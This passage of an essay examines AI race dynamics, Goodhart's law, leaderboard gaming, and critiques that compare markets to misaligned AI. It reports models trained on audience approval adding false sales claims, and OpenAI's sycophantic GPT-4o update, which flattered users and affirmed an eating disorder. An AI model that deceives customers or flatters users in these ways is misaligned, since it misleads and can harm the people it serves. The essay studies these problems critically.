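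For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks. The experts answered in three anonymous rounds in late 2025 and could revise their ratings after reading one another's reasons (the Delphi method). One of the risks was "competitive dynamics", in which developers or states race for advantage and become more likely to release unsafe systems.

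Experts gave it an average severity of 3.49 out of 5, tied with dangerous AI capabilities for the highest on the list. They estimated a 16.6% chance that it would cause a catastrophe within five years if organisations carried on as usual, compared with 21.5% for dangerous capabilities. A catastrophe here means something like more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses.

With practical safety measures in place, the experts thought competitive dynamics had a 5% to 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. Five other risks stayed above 10%, including dangerous capabilities and the concentration of power. Competition may be harder to correct than this comparison suggests, because the experts had to assume that the measures had been adopted, and competition may be what prevents companies and governments from adopting them. Saeri and colleagues stress that the percentages summarise beliefs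 and aren't calibrated forecasts. The study is good evidence that many experts take the race seriously, but it doesn't test whether the race works as it does in the models.

### Why race towards something that would kill you?

Katja Grace, who runs surveys of AI researchers, doubts that AI is a race of this kind. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), she compares three simple games.

In a simple model of an ordinary arms race, each side can spend 1 unit of resources on weapons, and a side with more weapons takes 10 units from the other. If your rival doesn't build weapons, building them gets you 9 units instead of nothing. If your rival does, building them limits your loss to 1 unit instead of 10. You are better off building either way.

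Now suppose that if anyone builds powerful AI, everything is destroyed. If one company builds it, that company loses 11 and its rival loses 10. If both build it, each loses 11, so neither has a reason to build, even if the other does. The same reasoning applies to someone who is sure that powerful AI would kill everyone, since they would gain nothing by winning the race.

Most people who worry about AI are less certain of destruction, so Grace's last game puts the chance at 50% if anyone builds. A side that builds alone can expect to lose 1, while a side that stays out as its rival builds can expect to lose 10. If both build, each can expect to lose 6, and if neither builds, neither loses anything. Each side therefore does best by doing whatever the other does. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together or a rabbit alone. Each prefers the stag but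 will settle for a rabbit if the other might leave.

In a prisoner's dilemma, a company breaks an agreement to be careful even if it is certain that its rival will keep it, whereas in a stag hunt, it keeps the agreement as long as it trusts its rival to do the same.

How dangerous must AI be for the race to become a stag hunt? *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, works this out for two sides. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* sets the value of nobody building at zero. If winning is worth W, a disaster costs D and the chance of disaster is p, a side that builds alone can expect (1 − p)W − pD. This is negative, and building alone is a mistake, when

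p > W/(W + D)

If a disaster is 9 times as bad as winning is good, a side does better to keep a mutual pause when the risk of disaster from breaking it exceeds 10%. If a disaster is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. How bad it would be to lose to a rival doesn't appear in the formula, because a side deciding whether to break a mutual pause isn't about to lose.

The two-company example never becomes a stag hunt, however large L is. This is because a second fast company doubles the risk there, from 10% to 20%, while in Grace's game it adds nothing. Suppose the risk stayed at 10% however many companies went fast, and L were 500:

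| | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Company is careful | 39 | −41 |
| Company is fast | 31 | −5 |

A company now does best by matching its rival. When the rival is fast, the company runs the same 10% risk of catastrophe whatever it does, so its choice depends only on the prize, however bad the catastrophe would be. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes the same effect in a race to AGI and concludes that fear of coming second will lead both sides to race.

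Grace also argues that being careful can be the better choice even against a rival who is racing. In one of her examples, the rival spends nothing on safety, and a player who prioritizes safety has no chance of winning. But half of that player's safety work also protects the rival's AI, and this is worth more than the lost chance of winning. She says the model probably isn't very good, but it does show that the better choice depends on how much one player's safety work protects the other's AI, a factor the two-company example leaves out.

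I think Grace's objection has to be limited to catastrophes that the winner wouldn't survive.

It works much less well when the harm falls mainly on other people. A company whose model helps criminals attack hospitals may face lawsuits and bad publicity, but it can still enjoy the prize. The payoffs then look like those in the first table, and the company does better by going fast. Grace herself noted in Time magazine in 2023 that most people may not care whether Meta beats Microsoft, while researchers and investors seeking fame and fortune might care a lot.

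In her blog post *AI as a Trojan horse race* (worldspiritsockpuppet, 2026), she adds that people can race even when the game they are in doesn't reward racing. She imagines cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do, without knowing whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. If AI companies are doing this, they are racing because they misjudge their own interests. The problem would then fail the second of the four tests, and better information should help to fix it.

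### When disagreement brings the race back

Grace's argument works best when everybody agrees about the danger, but people disagree about it. According to the LessWrong post, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% or more, while Sam Altman of OpenAI has said only that it is "not zero". Bengio and colleagues point out that evidence about AI's risks emerges slowly while capabilities improve quickly, so the disagreement could last for years.

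In the last table, both companies would be happy to stay careful. Suppose one of them comes to believe that going fast carries a risk of 8% instead of 10%. If its rival stays careful, it now expects 43 from going fast and 39 from being careful, so it goes fast. The more worried company then expects −41 if it stays careful and −5 if it goes fast, so it goes fast too. Both now expect less than if they had both stayed careful. The optimist, for example, expects 6 instead of 39.

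A disagreement of two percentage points is enough here because L is only a little above the level at which the race stops. If L were 2,000, the optimist would go fast only if it put the risk below about 4%. Larger catastrophes therefore make restraint more likely to hold, but a company that is optimistic enough will still go fast. The more companies there are, the more likely it is that at least one will be that optimistic.

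The worried company speeds up too only if its own speed adds little to the danger. If a second fast company would double the risk to 20%, as in the original example, the worried company expects to lose 41 if it stays careful and 60 if it speeds up, so it stays careful. There is then no race, but the public still faces the risk the optimist chose, and the optimist will probably win.

This makes the second test harder to apply. An optimist who honestly thinks the risk is low may be wrong, but isn't sacrificing human interests for money. A worried company that follows the optimist into the race is different, because it gives up a path it knows is better for fear of losing. Money can also influence beliefs about risk, as the Ethyl Corporation's reassuring test of leaded petrol showed.

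Companies can end up in a race because they suspect they might disagree about stopping, even if they don't. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that would each prefer to stop if the other did, but can't be sure that the other is rational. When trust is low, both race until disaster strikes. When trust is moderate, they might stop at once or race to the end, depending on what each expects. When trust is high, two rational companies are very unlikely to race forever.

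Being able to see whether a rival has stopped usually helps, but not always. If companies find out slowly, one that stops can't count on its rival stopping in time. If they find out faster, each may be tempted to wait for the other to stop first. Stopping becomes safe for both only when they find out fast enough.

Suspicion may matter even more between states, because they find it harder to inspect each other's work. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, write that many Americans believe a race with China is already under way, but that China doesn't yet appear set on racing to superintelligence. They warn that an American sprint to win could provoke China into racing. If they are right about China, part of the pressure on American companies comes from a mistaken belief that better information could correct.

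## How do sales, engagement and test scores pull AI away from what people need?

Competition can lead companies to build the wrong thing, as well as to build AI too fast. AI companies compete for sales, users' attention and places on public rankings, all of which are proxies for how useful their products are. If a company can raise one of these measures without making its product more useful, competition rewards it for doing so.

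### When a measure becomes a target

In 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical patterns tend to break down once governments use them to control the economy. He was writing about monetary policy, but people now apply Goodhart's law to almost any target, usually in a later wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises four ways this can happen, from a classification by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant:

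- The measure is only roughly related to the goal. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a basketball team that picks players by height alone. It will get tall players, but probably not the best ones.
- The relationship breaks down at the extremes. Height helps in basketball, but somebody nearly nine feet tall may struggle to run.
- The measure goes along with the goal but doesn't cause it. Informative answers tend to be long, so a program that learns to predict which answers people like may favour length. As *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) points out, training a chatbot to please that program can then produce longer answers that are no better.
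- Somebody games the measure, like a teacher who corrects pupils' answers before handing in their tests.

Goodhart's law has exceptions, though. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, treat a metric as the sum of the goal and an error. Suppose a company picks the products with the highest scores, and that the goal and the error both follow bell curves and are unrelated. If the goal varies more than the error, the products with very high scores will on average be worth about

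score × variance of goal ÷ (variance of goal + variance of error)

If products' true value has a variance of 4 and the score's error has a variance of 1, a product with a very high score is worth about 80% of that score. The score overstates the product's value, but a company that pursues higher scores still ends up with better products. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case benign.

The result changes if a few errors are enormous. The highest scores then come mostly from error, so selecting for them does little for the goal. In one of Majka and El-Mhamdi's examples, where the largest errors tend to occur when the goal is low, pushing the metric ever higher drives the goal to its minimum. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) also finds that when extreme errors are common enough, a higher score among the top scorers goes with a lower true value. We therefore have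 to look at what produces the highest scores before we condemn a metric that companies optimise.

### Competing for a place on a leaderboard

Chatbot Arena is a public ranking of AI models. Anyone can type in a question, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined two million of these contests and found that the organisers let a few companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4.

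Testing several versions of a model and reporting only the highest score raises a company's score even if all the versions are equally good. If luck typically moves each of 27 versions' scores up or down by about 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average.

Private testing mainly distorts what the public learns about a model, but a leaderboard can also influence how companies train the model. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test of similar questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Companies whose models appear more often in the Arena collect more of this data, and Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the total. The experiment shows that companies could benefit from training for the leaderboard, but not that any particular company did so.

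Several of the researchers work at Cohere, an AI company that competes on the leaderboard and had complained about how rarely its model appeared. They had a reason to criticize the Arena, but their count of Meta's versions doesn't depend on their opinion of it.

*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) suggests that some AI leaderboards measure how persuasive a model's answers are to typical users, rather than how well it does on long tasks with real consequences. Customers who rely on these rankings may choose the wrong model, though the harm is usually small.

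The leaderboard is a small example of the middle form of the override claim. A company that stopped testing privately while its rivals continued would probably drop in the ranking. But the organisers could easily fix this for everyone. Singh and colleagues propose that the organisers publish every score and limit each company to, for example, three private versions at a time.

### Rewarding only what can be counted

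Metrics also affect how people divide their time. Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, give the example of teachers paid according to their pupils' test results. These teachers may work harder but spend less time encouraging curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure.

Suppose a team at an AI company divides its time between making a chatbot engaging, which is easy to measure, and making its advice reliable, which is harder to measure. On a fixed salary, the team is happy to do 10 units of work and doesn't mind how it divides them. The company asks for 5 units of each. If the chatbot's value is the two amounts multiplied together, it is worth 25.

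Now the company adds a bonus for engagement. Moving work from advice to engagement earns the team money and takes no extra effort, so it moves all its work to engagement. Even if the bonus also gets the team to do 12 units of work instead of 10, the product is worth 12 × 0 = 0. This happens however small the bonus is. Holmström and Milgrom prove that in a case like this the best contract is a fixed wage, even though the company could measure engagement and the team would respond strongly to a bonus.

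This result holds only if the team can freely swap one kind of work for the other and the product is worthless without the work nobody can measure. If the product's value were the sum of the two amounts, the bonus would raise it from 10 to 12.

Holmström and Milgrom also give a formula for less extreme cases. If the company can measure engagement work perfectly and can't measure advice work at all, the best reward for a unit of engagement work is

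value of engagement work − (advice work lost × value of advice work)

Suppose another unit of engagement work is worth 10 to the company but leads the team to do half a unit less advice work. If a unit of advice work is worth 12, the best reward for the unit of engagement work is 10 − 6 = 4. If a unit of advice work is worth 24, the best reward is 10 − 12 = −2, so the company should discourage engagement work.

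These values, however, measure only what the work is worth to the company. If bad advice harms users but costs the company nothing, advice work is worth close to zero to the company, and its best reward for engagement is the full 10. A company that sets the bonus too high by mistake has a reason to lower it once it notices, but it may have no such reason when its users bear the harm.

Wells Fargo, an American bank, made the first kind of mistake. Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), describes how the bank pressed branch managers to meet sales goals, and some opened accounts without telling the customers. The accounts earned the bank about $2.6 million, but it paid $185 million in penalties, lost its chief executive and badly damaged its reputation.

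Holmström often recommends weakening the reward for what is easy to measure. An AI company can do this for its staff by paying fixed salaries, but it has much less control over its own rewards, which customers and investors decide. Holmström also does not think customer feedback is an easy way to measure quality, because unhappy customers speak up more often than happy ones and some important customers never respond.

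### What happens to things the target leaves out

Even a company that uses several metrics will probably leave something out. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines when pursuing an incomplete target eventually makes people worse off.

In one paper's example, the designers of a content recommendation system care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content variety and community well-being, and the total value is the sum of the four. Users' attention and screen space are limited, which the example represents by capping the sum of the squares of the four amounts at 100. The designers tell the system to maximise only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure than well-being.

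Suppose that nothing can fall below zero and that the system starts with plenty of variety and well-being. With made-up starting values, this could happen:

| | Revenue | Engagement | Variety | Well-being | Target | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| Some optimisation | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| More optimisation | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| Full optimisation | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

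The system does a lot of good at first. But once the total reaches 20, the harm from each gain in revenue and engagement outweighs the benefit. The last step raises the target by only about 0.1 and uses up all the remaining variety and well-being. Someone who watched only the target would see improvement throughout.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the total can eventually fall below any given level if two conditions hold. First, changing the world too far in any direction must be either impossible or undesirable, which tends to be true when people value each extra unit of something less and have to give up more to get it. Second, at least one thing the target leaves out must be able to get bad enough to pull the total below that level. In the table, nothing can fall below zero, so the damage is limited.

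The proof also assumes that the designers never change the target. If they can change it, the system can keep making people better off, as long as it doesn't waste resources and the designers keep updating the target to whatever people care about most at the time. But this works only if people react much faster than the system changes the world. A bad metric is more dangerous when AI develops quickly, because it can do more damage before anyone corrects it.

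### Training AI to win customers

Companies may end up with deceptive AI without asking for it. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen and Llama, to win over an audience with sales pitches for electronics on Amazon, campaign statements for election candidates, and social media posts about news articles.

Another AI model, GPT-4o-mini, played an audience of 20 characters with different biographies. For each product, the model being trained wrote two pitches. Each character commented on both and chose one, and El and Zou trained the model on the more popular pitch. In a version called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the characters' comments. El and Zou then tested the models on new products, candidates and articles, and used GPT-4o to check for false or misleading claims.

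With text feedback, the results were as follows:

| Model and task | Contests won against its untrained version | Deceptive messages before training | Deceptive messages after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, sales | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Qwen, sales | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Llama, elections | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Qwen, elections | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Llama, social media | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
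| Qwen, social media | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |

Deception rose in five of the six cases, even though the models were told to stay truthful. In one pitch, the trained model wrote that a watch case was made of silicone, but the product description didn't mention silicone.

The increases are less dramatic than El and Zou's summary suggests. It reports a 6.3% gain in sales alongside a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. The method that raised sales by 6.3% raised deceptive marketing by 5.7%. Even the 14% rise was from about 23 misleading pitches in 1,024 to about 27.

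The results also depend on the audience. When El and Zou replaced the biographies with profiles listing only facts such as age, education and income, misleading sales pitches and populist campaign statements still increased, but false claims in the campaign statements didn't increase on average.

El and Zou also tested one set of pitches on real people, who preferred the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%. This is close to the simulated result, so the simulation seems to predict fairly well which pitch people will like, but it can't predict what happens after they buy. A real customer can discover that the case isn't silicone, return it and leave a bad review, while the simulated characters never received a product. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might punish false claims in ways their characters couldn't.

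The experiment is good evidence that selecting for popularity can make a model less honest without anyone intending it, but weak evidence of how often this happens in real markets. Companies can also refuse some of this business. OpenAI's system blocked El and Zou when they tried to train one of its models on election content, though they found no similar barrier for sales or social media.

### The update that flattered its users

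In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. AI researchers call this sycophancy. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a case, reported by Bloomberg, in which ChatGPT supplied affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness after a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for them.

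When OpenAI trains a model with reinforcement learning, it rewards answers according to several signals, such as whether they are correct and safe. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users also tend to reward answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check.

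Before the release, the update did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of its pre-release tests measured it. The company therefore had only the testers' impressions to weigh against the good results, and it released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

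OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, user feedback and the company's own monitoring had made the problem clear. That night OpenAI changed the instructions ChatGPT receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

In its first public explanation, reposted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It then promised to add tests for sycophancy, to give more weight to expert testers, and to block releases over problems with a model's behaviour even when user trials go well.

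Judged by the four tests, the case clearly involved a better alternative, because OpenAI went back to it. It is harder to say whether incentives explain the release. OpenAI describes an honest mistake, and nothing in its account suggests that managers expected harm and went ahead for the money, though the company would naturally prefer that explanation. The account also shows that OpenAI had plenty of data on what users liked but no pre-release measure of flattery. A company that earns money from popular products has a stronger incentive to collect data on what users like than to measure flattery.

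The case clearly fails the third test. OpenAI's managers could have held the update back, and they withdrew it without losing their business.

### Which harms does user feedback catch?

The GPT-4o case arguably shows that the market works, since users complained and the company fixed the product within days. A company that keeps annoying its customers will lose them, and it can also measure that loss by counting how many people still use the product a year later.

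Long-term retention is probably a better metric than a thumbs-up. If the designers in the content example added variety to the target, leaving out only well-being, full optimisation would give a total of about 17.3. That is better than the 14.1 under the narrower target and the 16 at the start, but worse than the 20 that people could have had.

But retention is also a proxy. A student who learns algebra from an AI tutor may cancel the subscription because the tutoring worked, while one who can't do homework without the tutor will keep paying. A user who enjoys an AI's constant agreement may also stay for years. A company that optimises for retention would count the dependent student and the flattered user as successes.

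User feedback works best when the harm is sudden, obvious to the person who suffers it and easy to trace to the product. The GPT-4o update met these conditions unusually well because the model's behaviour changed over a couple of days, and many people noticed at once and could compare it with the previous version. If ChatGPT had become slightly more flattering every month for two years, users might have complained much less.

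Feedback also misses harm to people who aren't customers. A candidate who wins votes with an AI-written falsehood has no reason to complain about the AI, and the voters never chose it. The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues judged AI users and the wider public most vulnerable to AI's risks, but held developers and governments most responsible for dealing with them. Users can at least leave, but this helps them only if a rival offers something better, and rivals competing on the same metric may have the same fault. People may also keep using a product they wish didn't exist, as the TikTok experiment showed.

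Slow harms are also hard to catch because a model can change before researchers finish studying it. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in about its first year, so a year-long study of whether the model made people lonelier or worse at thinking for themselves would have spanned several versions.

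## Are markets and governments already acting like misaligned AI?

Several writers believe that whole economies are chasing the wrong metric, as a single company can. They compare companies, markets and governments to a misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues a goal people wouldn't want it to. The usual example is the paperclip maximiser, from a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Someone asks a superintelligent AI to make paperclips, and it turns everything it can get hold of, including people, into paperclips.

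### Where the comparison comes from

*Meditations on Moloch* (Alexander, 2014), an essay by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, gives the most general version of the argument. Alexander imagines rats on an island with so much food that they have time to make art. As they multiply, food runs short. Some rats give up art to spend more time looking for food, and those rats are more likely to survive. After a few generations, none of the rats make art, and they are no better fed than before.

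Alexander finds the same pattern wherever competitors can gain an edge by sacrificing something they value. Once everyone has made the sacrifice, no one has an edge and they have all lost what they gave up. He calls this Moloch, after the god in a poem by Allen Ginsberg. His examples include sweatshops, arms races, and politicians who keep prison sentences long because a murder by one released prisoner could end their careers.

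Two science fiction writers applied the idea to companies in December 2017. *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (Chiang, 2017) responds to Elon Musk's example of an AI that picks strawberries so single-mindedly that it covers the Earth with strawberry fields. Chiang wrote that this AI grows exponentially and destroys its competitors, as every technology start-up wishes it could. The AI also lacks insight, the ability to step back and ask whether what it is doing is a good idea. The people who run companies presumably have insight, but in Chiang's view capitalism doesn't reward them for using it.

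In *Dude, you broke the Future!*, a talk at a hackers' congress in Leipzig, Stross described corporations as "very old, very slow" AIs. A company has an overt goal, such as making beer or electric cars, and an implicit goal of earning revenue, without which it fails. It usually earns revenue by pursuing the overt goal, but sometimes it changes its surroundings so that money comes in anyway. For instance, car companies lobbied for laws that favoured cars, and the suburbs that grew up around cars were hard to serve by bus or tram.

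The most recent version is about AI itself. *Is AI the Paperclip?* (Nielsen, 2026) quotes the writer Nicholas Carr, who reads Bostrom's story as a fable about "people making AIs" and asks whether we aren't already harvesting the world's resources to optimise AI.

The four writers draw different lessons, but their shared argument goes roughly like this:

1. A system is misaligned if it effectively pursues a goal that leaves out much of what people value.
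2. Companies pursue revenue, and politicians and states pursue votes or power, because rivals replace those that don't.
3. Revenue, votes and power sometimes come apart from what people value.
4. When this happens, the people inside the system can't change its goal.

Therefore, markets and governments sometimes behave as a misaligned AI would.

The fourth premise is the most doubtful. It is the third of the four tests, applied to a whole economy. Chiang himself doesn't seem to accept it, since he wants companies to rethink how they practise capitalism, which wouldn't help much if their rivals would ruin them for it.

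Carr's version is the easiest to check. The annual investment in AI that Goldman Sachs expects is a little over 1% of world output, while a paperclip maximiser would use all of it. The share may keep growing, but people still spend nearly everything they have on other things.

### Does the comparison make AI risk imaginary?

Chiang thought that fears of superintelligent AI were probably sincere but did not necessarily reflect a real threat. He wrote that billionaires imagined an AI that would stop at nothing because they had adopted that attitude themselves.

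Replying in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), Alexander agreed that the resemblance is real. Evolution optimises for reproduction, capitalism for money and politics for electability, and none of them optimises for everything people care about. Facebook's employees all know that people enjoy seeing their friends offline, but the company has no incentive to act on this. Alexander expected a superintelligent AI likewise to know what people value but have no incentive to act on it.

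However, a resemblance between two things can't show that one of them will never exist. People call the Pentagon's budget a black hole, but that isn't evidence about black holes. A fusion power plant would resemble a star because similar processes happen inside both, and that doesn't mean nobody will build one. Alexander added that the worry about AI didn't start with Silicon Valley's billionaires. Bostrom, an Oxford professor, and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky developed it before the technology industry took an interest.

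Some of Alexander's readers protested that Chiang was really writing about capitalism and used AI only to introduce the subject. They have a point, since much of Chiang's essay is about the power of Google, Facebook and Amazon, which Alexander barely discusses. But Chiang also cast doubt on AI risk, and the comparison between companies and AI doesn't support that doubt. If anything, it weakens it, because if an organisation full of people who know better can pursue the wrong goal, a machine with no people in it probably can too. Another reader connected the two worries by pointing out that the most likely builders of a very powerful AI are companies that care mostly about money.

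Chiang and Stross also doubted in 2017 that very capable AI was close. Chiang noted that no robot could walk into your kitchen and cook scrambled eggs, and Stross saw little evidence that human-like, self-directed AI would arrive any time soon. These doubts are much less convincing now, given the length of the tasks that models can finish. But their arguments about companies don't depend on how capable AI is.

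### How companies differ from a rogue machine

The people in a company can object, as employees did publicly when they signed *Pacing the Frontier*. Stross answers that a company can replace any of its people, including a chief executive who damages it, and keeps each worker only as long as software can't do the job more efficiently. This is less true of leading AI researchers because rivals compete to hire them, which gives them more power over their employers than most workers have. Still, the signatories petitioned the government instead of refusing to work, which suggests they didn't think their own power was enough.

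Companies are also slow. Leaded petrol spread slowly enough for officials to ban it in some places, though the bans didn't last. Regulators and companies work at similar speeds because both rely on people meeting to make decisions. An AI that made thousands of decisions before regulators first met would be much harder to correct, so the word "slow" in Stross's phrase is important.

A company exists only because the law allows it to. Stross explains that until 1844, founding a company in Britain required a royal charter or an act of Parliament. Companies also die often, whereas nobody expects a superintelligent AI to accept bankruptcy without resisting. According to Stross, the typical lifespan of a large American company in the S&P 500 index fell from 60 years in the 1950s to less than 20 by 2017, largely because companies take one another over.

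Legal pressure can also change what a company sells. Chiang asked why Facebook didn't offer a paid version without advertisements, and answered that the company didn't want to. In November 2023 its owner, Meta, began selling one in Europe in response to EU law. But companies help to write the laws that bind them, as the car industry did, so a government's power to dissolve a company is little evidence of how often it will use that power.

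The most important difference between companies and a paperclip maximiser is that companies need workers and customers. Alexander gives the example of an Ethiopian coffee plantation that sells to Americans and would sacrifice almost anything to beat its competitors. It can't let its coffee get too bad, or Americans will stop buying it, and it can't treat its workers too badly, or they will leave. Competition therefore makes the plantation serve both groups fairly well, whatever its owner cares about.

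But Alexander uses the plantation to show how fragile this arrangement is. If the owner discovers a pesticide that raises yields but secretly makes customers ill, the owner can sell coffee without serving the people who drink it. If someone invents a robot that picks coffee better and more cheaply, the owner has no reason to care what the workers want.

### Is capitalism to blame?

One of Alexander's readers objected that goals and values diverge under any economic system, and that the results are probably worse where the state uses force more freely. Another suggested that a one-party dictatorship building a digital totalitarian state resembles a superintelligent AI more than any company does.

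Soviet history supports the view that institutions can endanger people even when no shareholder stands to profit. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, then secretly built up the largest biological weapons programme in the world. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people.

Rivalry with the United States explains much of the Soviet weapons programme, but the country's planners could also do harm without a rival. Soviet whaling fleets had output targets and killed about 180,000 more whales than they reported, although the country had little use for much of the catch.

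This is a serious problem for Chiang's version, which blames capitalism. It does little to weaken Alexander's, because many of his examples, such as arms races, have nothing to do with markets. Markets may still be to blame in the case of AI, where private companies do most of the racing. But a government could nationalise every AI company in the country and still be in a race with other governments.

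Alexander considers whether a monarch could fix the problem from outside the competition, having in theory already won every contest and so having no incentives to obey. In practice, a monarch needs generals and officials and must keep them happy or lose the throne. Alexander also warns that giving one person that much power risks getting someone like Stalin.

### What if institutions stop needing people?

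If companies serve people because they need them, they may stop when they no longer do. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) bases its whole argument on this worry. In its example, people can buy coffee because thousands of others, mostly acting out of self-interest, grow, ship and sell it. The buyers have money mainly because they can do useful work themselves.

Kulveit and colleagues think that today's economies, cultures and states are fairly well aligned with human interests, for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting, boycotting and going on strike. People also influence them just by being necessary to them. This second kind of influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state that could do without people.

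AI could weaken both kinds. If a machine can do your job, your employer has less reason to keep you happy, and your strike isn't much of a threat. This can happen without any AI rebelling or anyone planning it.

#### The economy

Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, and Kulveit and colleagues put labour's share at about 60% for more than a century. They expect competition to push companies to hand over more and more work and decisions to AI. A company can copy an AI system immediately, while a human expert needs years of training. Employers must pay taxes on human workers and follow rules about their safety, but few such costs apply to AI. People may also stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which would make AI more necessary.

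People could become richer while this happens. Suppose an economy produces 100, of which people spend 70 on themselves. AI then raises production to 500 and people's spending to 100. They can buy more than before, but their share has fallen from 70% to 20%, and the rest goes to data centres and whatever else AI systems and their operators need. Companies that used to design nearly everything for people now have much bigger customers. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment.

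In the absolute version, people struggle to get what they need. If demand from data centres pushes up the price of land and energy until everything people buy costs twice as much, their 100 buys only what 50 used to, and they are worse off than when they started.

Wages might not give much warning. In a simplified model from Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise early in automation and collapse before AI can do every task. This part of the argument is still a prediction, since most production needs human workers. American workers' share of income has slipped recently, but that could have many causes.

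#### Culture

Kulveit and colleagues treat culture as a competition between ideas. Some ideas, such as a good recipe, spread because they help the people who hold them. Others spread by exploiting people's weaknesses, but an idea that ruins its followers tends to disappear with them, which has limited how destructive a culture can become.

If AI systems write, recommend and read much of what circulates, an idea could spread even if its human followers do badly or it has none. AI could also test new versions of a message much faster than people can learn to resist them. Society took years to recognise the dangers of spam and online radicalisation, and it may have less time to recognise those of deepfakes and AI romantic partners.

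People might not notice a decline. Kulveit and colleagues compare humanity's possible future to the present situation of many Indigenous peoples in North America, who have more ways than ever to make and share their art but little influence over the countries around them.

Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023, is an early case of an idea spreading through machines. Users shared their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text became training data for later models. Other companies' models could then take on the same personality after a few lines of prompting. This did little harm, and it falls far short of a culture that doesn't need people.

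Consumer spending may not be enough to make AI-produced culture serve people's interests. People who still have money can pay for culture they like, so AI would have to please them, but the students who would pay to get rid of TikTok showed that pleasing people isn't the same as serving them. Culture also shapes what people want, so they may come to prefer whatever AI produces most of.

#### The state

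Governments have needed their citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues cite historical work that attributes the spread of public schools and political rights to this need, since a state that wants skilled workers and motivated soldiers has to offer them something in return. Even a dictator needs police officers, who can refuse to shoot.

AI could reduce each of these needs. A government could raise most of its revenue from AI companies and use automated surveillance and weapons to prevent an uprising. Countries that live on oil revenue, which political scientists call rentier states, provide a partial test. They tend to be less responsive to their citizens because they don't rely on taxing them.

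Norway is an exception. It has a lot of oil and remains one of the world's most democratic countries, probably because it was a democracy before it found the oil. It also still taxes its citizens heavily. So strong institutions may survive when a government suddenly stops needing its citizens' money, but we can't be sure they would survive if the government didn't need its citizens' work either.

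### How losses in one place spread

Markets and governments might keep each other in check. The government can regulate companies that stop serving people, and the public can turn against a government that does the same.

Kulveit and colleagues reply that influence works just as well in the other direction. For decades, the tobacco industry used its profits to sway government policy and public attitudes to smoking. A company that replaces workers with AI could likewise spend some of the savings lobbying for laws that let it replace more, and persuading the public that this is progress.

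Even a successful solution to an economic problem can create a political one. Suppose AI takes most jobs, and the government taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income. Nobody goes hungry, but citizens now depend on the state for their income, and the state depends much less on their work and taxes. It can threaten to cut their income, and they have little labour or tax to withhold in response.

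The same is true of culture. If people ask the state to protect them from manipulative AI content, officials get to decide what everyone may see. Kulveit and colleagues think a fix for one system has to account for the other two, not that governments should do nothing.

### Won't people still own the AI?

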